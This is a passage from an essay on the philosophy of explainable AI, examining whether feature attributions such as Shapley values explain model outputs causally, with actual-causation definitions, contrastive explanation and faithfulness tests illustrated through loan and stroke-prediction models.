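Philosophers have also tried to define explanation without causes. *What Does Explainable AI Explain?* (Freiesleben, 2022) recounts Wesley Salmon's 1971 proposal that a fact explains an outcome if it makes a statistical difference to it. Critics objected to the focus on association, and causal accounts became more prominent.

Freiesleben does not require explanations of machine learning to be causal. He divides them by whether they concern association or causation, and by whether they concern the model or the phenomenon it predicts, using a model that predicts strokes as his example.

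| Question | Who might ask it |
|---|---|
| How is a feature associated with the prediction? | A physician who wants to know whether she can rely on the model |
| How does intervening on a feature affect the prediction? | An insurer who does not want customers to game the model |
| How is a feature associated with strokes? | A scientist looking for unknown predictors |
| How does intervening on a feature affect strokes? | A patient who wants to lower their risk |

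The division is useful because a correct answer to one of these questions may not answer another. "If the patient had a body mass index of 27 instead of 33, the model would have predicted no stroke" is a claim about the model, but the patient may take it as health advice. Freiesleben and his co-authors argue that recommendations should aim to improve the real outcome, because otherwise they may only teach people to game the model.

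Freiesleben seems to give the physician the wrong question, though. In his example, she disagrees with a prediction and wants to know which features the model focused on. She cannot learn that from an association, and she might recheck a measurement that had no influence on the prediction. She needs to know how changing a feature would affect the prediction. The question about association better suits a hospital that wants to know which groups of patients tend to get high scores.

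Developers sometimes offer non-causal information alongside causal explanations. Madsen and colleagues want users of their language model to be able to ask "Where is the output coming from?" The system answers by retrieving the training texts whose internal representations are most similar to the output's. Madsen and colleagues make clear that this shows similarity, not causation, because claiming that a text influenced the output would require estimating what the model would have done after different training. The retrieved texts may still help a user check a fact, but they do not explain why the model produced the output.

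The argument therefore covers only answers to "Why did the model return this output?", not everything that people call an explanation. Whether associations also explain is partly a dispute about the word "explain", but the word affects how people understand the answer. Freiesleben cites psychological research in which people found causes more explanatory than probabilistic associations. If a bank tells an applicant that her income "explains" two fifths of her score, she will probably take this as a causal claim.

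### Whether inputs cause a function's value

One can also object to the premise that the dependence is causal. The square of 3 is 9, but 3 does not cause 9. A model is also a function, so its output seems to follow from its input by mathematics alone.

Some explanations are mathematical. Nobody can divide 23 strawberries evenly among three children, because 23 is not divisible by 3. Euler proved that no walk could cross each of Königsberg's bridges exactly once, because of how the bridges were connected. A dependence is not necessarily causal just because one could intervene on the facts that explain something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Woodward recognizes cases in which such an intervention is possible but the dependence is mathematical. Königsberg seems to be one of them, since an eighth bridge would have made the walk possible.

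The reply is that the bank runs its model on a computer, which is a physical system. A clerk types an entry, the computer's memory changes, and a logit appears a moment later. The function describes which output follows which input, much as the equation for the wire describes which field goes with which charge. That equation is no reason to deny that the charge causes the field. The connection between entry and logit can also break if a chip fails, unlike a mathematical fact such as 23 not being divisible by 3.

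The reply is convincing about how a particular output depends on particular inputs. Other facts about a model do have mathematical explanations. Softmax probabilities add up to 1 because the formula divides each term by the sum of all the terms, and no change to the input would alter that. This only slightly weakens the argument, because interventionists can accept that some explanations are non-causal.

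### Causes that make no difference alone

Claims about interventions seem to fail as explanations when two features are each sufficient for the outcome. For the applicant with a passport and a driving license, removing either document alone leaves the logit at 4, yet both documents seem to explain it. Woodward's definition supports the general claim that a passport raises the logit, because it does so for people without a license, but this applicant's logit is harder to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Scientific Explanation* restricts the simple test of whether the outcome would have occurred without the supposed cause to cases with a single causal path and no back-up causes.

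Philosophers call the cause of a particular event an actual cause. The most prominent definition comes from Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, and Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, present its modified version. A variable's value, or the values of several variables together, are an actual cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

- The variables had those values and the outcome occurred.
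- The outcome would not have occurred if the variables had had other values while certain further variables kept their actual values.
- No smaller group of the variables meets the previous condition.

Halpern and Pass illustrate actual causation with a version of the Suzy and Billy example in which Suzy's rock reaches the bottle first. If she had not thrown it, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle. But Billy's rock did not hit the intact bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is an actual cause. Billy's throw is not, because if we hold fixed that Suzy's rock hit the bottle, it breaks whether or not Billy throws.

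Software can work the same way. Suppose the bank's program looks for a passport first and opens the license only if there is none. For the applicant with both, the program never accepted the license. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the passport, the logit falls from 4 to 0, so the passport is an actual cause and the license is not.

Now suppose that the program reads both documents and takes the maximum. Removing either document alone does not lower the logit, even with other facts held fixed. Only removing both does, so the definition counts the passport and the license together as the cause, and each document as a part of it. A bank employee would more naturally say that the applicant had "a passport or a license". Halpern and Pass extend the definition to cover causes of this either-or form.

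The two programs return the same logit for every application, so nobody could distinguish them by changing the inputs and reading the outputs. A marginal or conditional Shapley value cannot distinguish them either, because it depends only on the function and the data. An engineer would have to read the code or intervene inside the program.

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a rejected loan applicant. A bank checks the credit scores of men and rejects everyone else without a check. It rejects Alice, who has bad credit. If she had been a man, she would have failed the check, and if her credit had been better, the bank would still have rejected her without one. SHAP and similar methods tend to split the responsibility about evenly between gender and credit. But Alice never had a credit check,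 so she did not fail one. If we hold fixed that she did not fail a check and change her gender, she gets the loan, so her gender is the actual cause.

This is intuitively the right answer, but it depends on how the analyst describes the bank's procedure. Alice neither passed nor failed a credit check. Suppose the analyst instead uses the variable "passed a credit check", and the bank lends to exactly those who pass. If that variable is held at "no", Alice is still rejected after her gender is changed. Letting it vary makes no difference, because a man with her credit would not pass. Under this description, only gender and credit together count as the cause. If the procedure is software, its code can help settle which description is better, although two engineers might still choose different variables.

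Claims about actual causes are still claims about interventions, but these interventions set several variables at once and hold some of them at their actual values. The example of the two documents therefore refutes the simpler view that a feature explains an output only if changing that feature alone would change the output, but it does not refute Woodward's premise.

Some counterfactuals are harder to read as claims about interventions. Halpern and Pass point out that people also reason backward from a changed fact to what must have been different earlier, which philosophers call backtracking. Suppose that postcode and income are correlated only because both depend on the wealth of the applicant's parents. Someone might say that if the applicant's income had been low, her parents would probably have been poor, she would have lived elsewhere, and her logit would have been lower. This resembles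 the observational reading because it relies on the correlation, whereas an intervention on income would leave her parents' wealth and her postcode unchanged.

Halpern and Pass want a definition of causality that allows backtracking, while Woodward's premise excludes it. Excluding it is right for an applicant deciding what to do, since changing her income now cannot make her parents richer in the past. But a bank that tells her "If your income had been higher, your score would have been higher" should also tell her what else it assumes would have been different.

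### Why this rather than that

A feature's effect depends on the baseline. Having six bank accounts helped an applicant compared with having none but hurt them compared with having four, so it may seem that neither effect can be the explanation.

Kumar and colleagues draw on Miller's review of how people explain things to one another. According to Miller, a person who asks why P happened wants to know why P happened rather than some alternative Q, which philosophers call the foil. "Why is my predicted risk higher than it would be with four accounts?" and "Why is it lower than it would be with none?" can therefore have different answers. Claims about interventions have the right form because each compares two settings. They are incomplete only if the explainer leaves out one of the settings.

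Shapley values also have a foil. Together they usually explain why the model gave this output rather than the average one. Kumar and colleagues object that there may be no case with the average output. In the loan model, the average logit is 0, but every applicant gets either +1 or −1. A rejected applicant presumably wants to know why her logit is −1 rather than +1. Using an approved applicant as the baseline would match that question better.

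People also prefer some contrasts to others. In an example that Kumar and colleagues take from the philosopher Peter Lipton, beetles with either of two mutations grow unusually long wings at certain temperatures. People prefer to explain the difference from a beetle with normal wings by citing the temperature, because neither mutation is necessary on its own. Kumar and colleagues consider this preference fundamentally at odds with dividing the credit additively.

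The conflict is smaller than they suggest. For a beetle with both mutations, compared with a baseline of normal temperature and no mutations, the Shapley value is 2/3 for temperature and 1/6 for each mutation. Temperature therefore ranks first by a wide margin, as Lipton would want. But a reader could not tell from these numbers that the wings would have been normal at the baseline temperature, or that removing one mutation would have made no difference.

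Measuring interventions mainly helps make an explanation correct, and does not determine which correct explanation a person needs. Halpern and Pass cite Peter Gärdenfors's example of Mr. Johansson, who has lung cancer after years of working with asbestos. Someone who already knows about the asbestos will not accept it as an explanation. Freiesleben describes similar norms from research on conversation, which require an explanation to be correct, relevant, informative without too much detail, and presented in a helpful way.

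Some philosophers conclude that what counts as an explanation depends on who is asking. Freiesleben disagrees, and thinks context only helps to select a good explanation from those that are already genuine. That seems right for a model's outputs. The postcode entry has the same effect on the logit whoever asks, even if an applicant and an engineer need to hear different things.

### What a Shapley value predicts

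Each term in the formula for a marginal Shapley value is the effect of setting one more feature, so the value is built entirely from interventions. But it need not equal the effect of any change a person might make. The table compares three models for an applicant with both documents, using no documents as the baseline.

| Logit | Shapley value of each document | Effect of removing one | Effect of removing both |
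|---|---|---|---|
| 4·max(X1, X2), where either is enough | 2 | 0 | −4 |
| 2·X1 + 2·X2, where each adds something | 2 | −2 | −4 |
| 4·X1·X2, where both are needed | 2 | −4 | −4 |

The Shapley value is 2 in every row, but removing one document lowers the logit by 0, 2 or 4. The values do predict the effect of removing both documents, because they must add up to the total. They also predict how much the passport adds on average when someone adds the documents to an empty application in random order. But an applicant who has already sent both documents is not starting from an empty application. Kumar and colleagues note that the effect of changing one input is only one of the many contributions that the Shapley value averages.

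Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, which Urbaniak and colleagues describe, does distinguish the first model from the last. It is 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of other variables that must change before the outcome depends on the feature. If the outcome is a logit of 4, each document has a responsibility of 1/2 when either document alone is enough to produce it, and 1 when both are needed. But responsibility is not measured in logits, so it does not predict the size of an effect either.

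Sarpong and Commey list three causal claims that applied papers have made on the basis of attributions:

- The feature caused the prediction.
- Raising the feature by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its attribution.
- One feature is more important than another for the underlying phenomenon.

They reject all three unless strong assumptions about the data hold. That is the right reason to reject the claim about the phenomenon, but the claim about raising a feature by one unit fails for a simpler reason. An attribution is not a slope. If f = 3x, the average of x is 0, and a person has x = 2, then the attribution is 6, but raising x by one unit raises the output by only 3.

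People can also infer the wrong direction of change from an attribution. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a score f = 2 − (x − 1)², where x is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The average score is 0, and a person with x = 1 scores 2, so the attribution of x is +2. That is already the highest possible score, and raising x to 2 would lower it to 1, but the person might conclude from the positive attribution that a higher x would improve it.

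Marginal Shapley values partly justify the claim that a feature caused a prediction, but observational ones do not. A nonzero marginal value shows that the model's output depends on the feature for some inputs, not that the feature was an actual cause of this particular output. For example, the license gets a value of 2 even in the program that found a passport and never opened the license.

Such misreadings can affect decisions. Kumar and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and colleagues in which many data scientists misunderstood what a SHAP analysis represents but still relied on it to judge whether a model was ready to deploy.

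### Attributions as tested predictions

One of the conditions that Madsen and colleagues set for a faithful attribution, that it predict the effects of interventions, would rule out many of these misreadings. Let Δℓ be the change in the logit when somebody runs the model with the intervention, and let Δℓ̂ be the change that one would calculate from the attribution alone, without that run. The attribution meets the condition, which they call agreement, if

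$$|\Delta\ell - \Delta\hat{\ell}| \le \xi$$

for every intervention in a stated family, where ξ is a stated tolerance. The family and the tolerance do for an attribution what the limits of extension do for the law of the spring. They tell the user where the explanation holds.

An earlier measure, infidelity, rests on a similar idea. Sarpong and Commey give its definition, which comes from Yeh and colleagues:

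$$E_I\bigl[\bigl(I^{\top}\phi - (f(x) - f(x-I))\bigr)^2\bigr]$$

Here I is the vector of amounts subtracted from the inputs, and φ is the vector of attributions used to predict the resulting change. Infidelity is an average, so it can be low even if the prediction is badly wrong for a few interventions, whereas agreement limits the error for each intervention.

To see what the condition can reveal, suppose again that either the passport or the license is enough for a logit of 4, and that the family of interventions is removing the passport, removing the license and removing both. The true effects are 0, 0 and −4. We predict the effect of removing both by adding the two attributions.

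| Attribution of each document | Predicted effect of removing one | Predicted effect of removing both | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (the Shapley value) | −2 | −4 | 2 |
| 0 (the effect of removing it alone) | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 1.33 | −1.33 | −2.67 | 1.33 |

No other pair of numbers has a largest error below 1.33. If both predictions for single removals are within m of the true value of 0, the predicted fall for removing both is at most 2m, so it misses the true fall of 4 by at least 4 − 2m. This error is at most m only if m is at least 4/3. With a tolerance of 1, every additive attribution therefore fails, so one number per document cannot describe this model. The sentence "Either document is enough" predicts all three effects correctly.

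The choice of family matters as much as the tolerance. If the family includes only single removals, an attribution of 0 for each document passes with no error, although the documents are responsible for the whole logit. Madsen and colleagues have a separate requirement, coverage, under which the attributed variables must account for at least a stated fraction of the prediction and the developer must report the rest. Coverage would catch this case because the two zeros account for none of the 4 logits.

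A tolerance can also be too large relative to the effects. If the family includes only changes to single words in a letter, and none of them changes the logit by more than 0.05, an attribution of 0 to every word passes with a tolerance of 0.1. Even a small error matters near a threshold. Suppose a bank approves applications with a logit above 0, and an applicant's logit is 0.2. If the attribution predicts that a change will lower the logit by 0.1 but the change lowers it by 0.3, the error of 0.2 is enough for the bank to reject an applicant who expected approval.

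Some attributions meet the condition too easily. Madsen and colleagues get a word's score by running the model with that word masked, so the score is the measured result of that replacement, not a prediction of it. Masking two words together would be a real test, because their joint effect may differ from the sum of their separate effects.

The model from Madsen and colleagues calculates each logit as a sum of contributions from concepts plus a remainder, so the effect of removing a concept's contribution is exactly predictable. But the label on the contribution may still mislead. In their example, a variable labeled "sports" also carries information about gender. An engineer can use the number to predict correctly what happens when they change the variable, but a person who reads the label will misunderstand what the engineer changed. Madsen and colleagues treat this as a failure of semantic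 rather than causal faithfulness. They require each label to describe its variable accurately, which measuring logits cannot establish.

The proposal handles several of the objections well. Each intervention in the family specifies a replacement value, so the attribution must include a contrast. The test only compares predicted and observed logits, so it doesn't matter whether the dependence is causal or mathematical. An observational score for income in the loan model would fail to predict the effect of changing the income entry, but it would still show what someone could infer from the applicant's income.

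Actual causes are harder to account for, because a family of interventions that changes only the inputs cannot distinguish the program that looks for a passport first from the one that reads both documents. The family would have to include interventions inside the program, such as removing the passport while preventing the program from accepting the license.

Making the prediction more accurate does not ensure that it answers the applicant's question. If she asks whether a pay rise would get her the loan, even an exact prediction of how the model's output changes with the income entry does not account for whether she would also move to another postcode.
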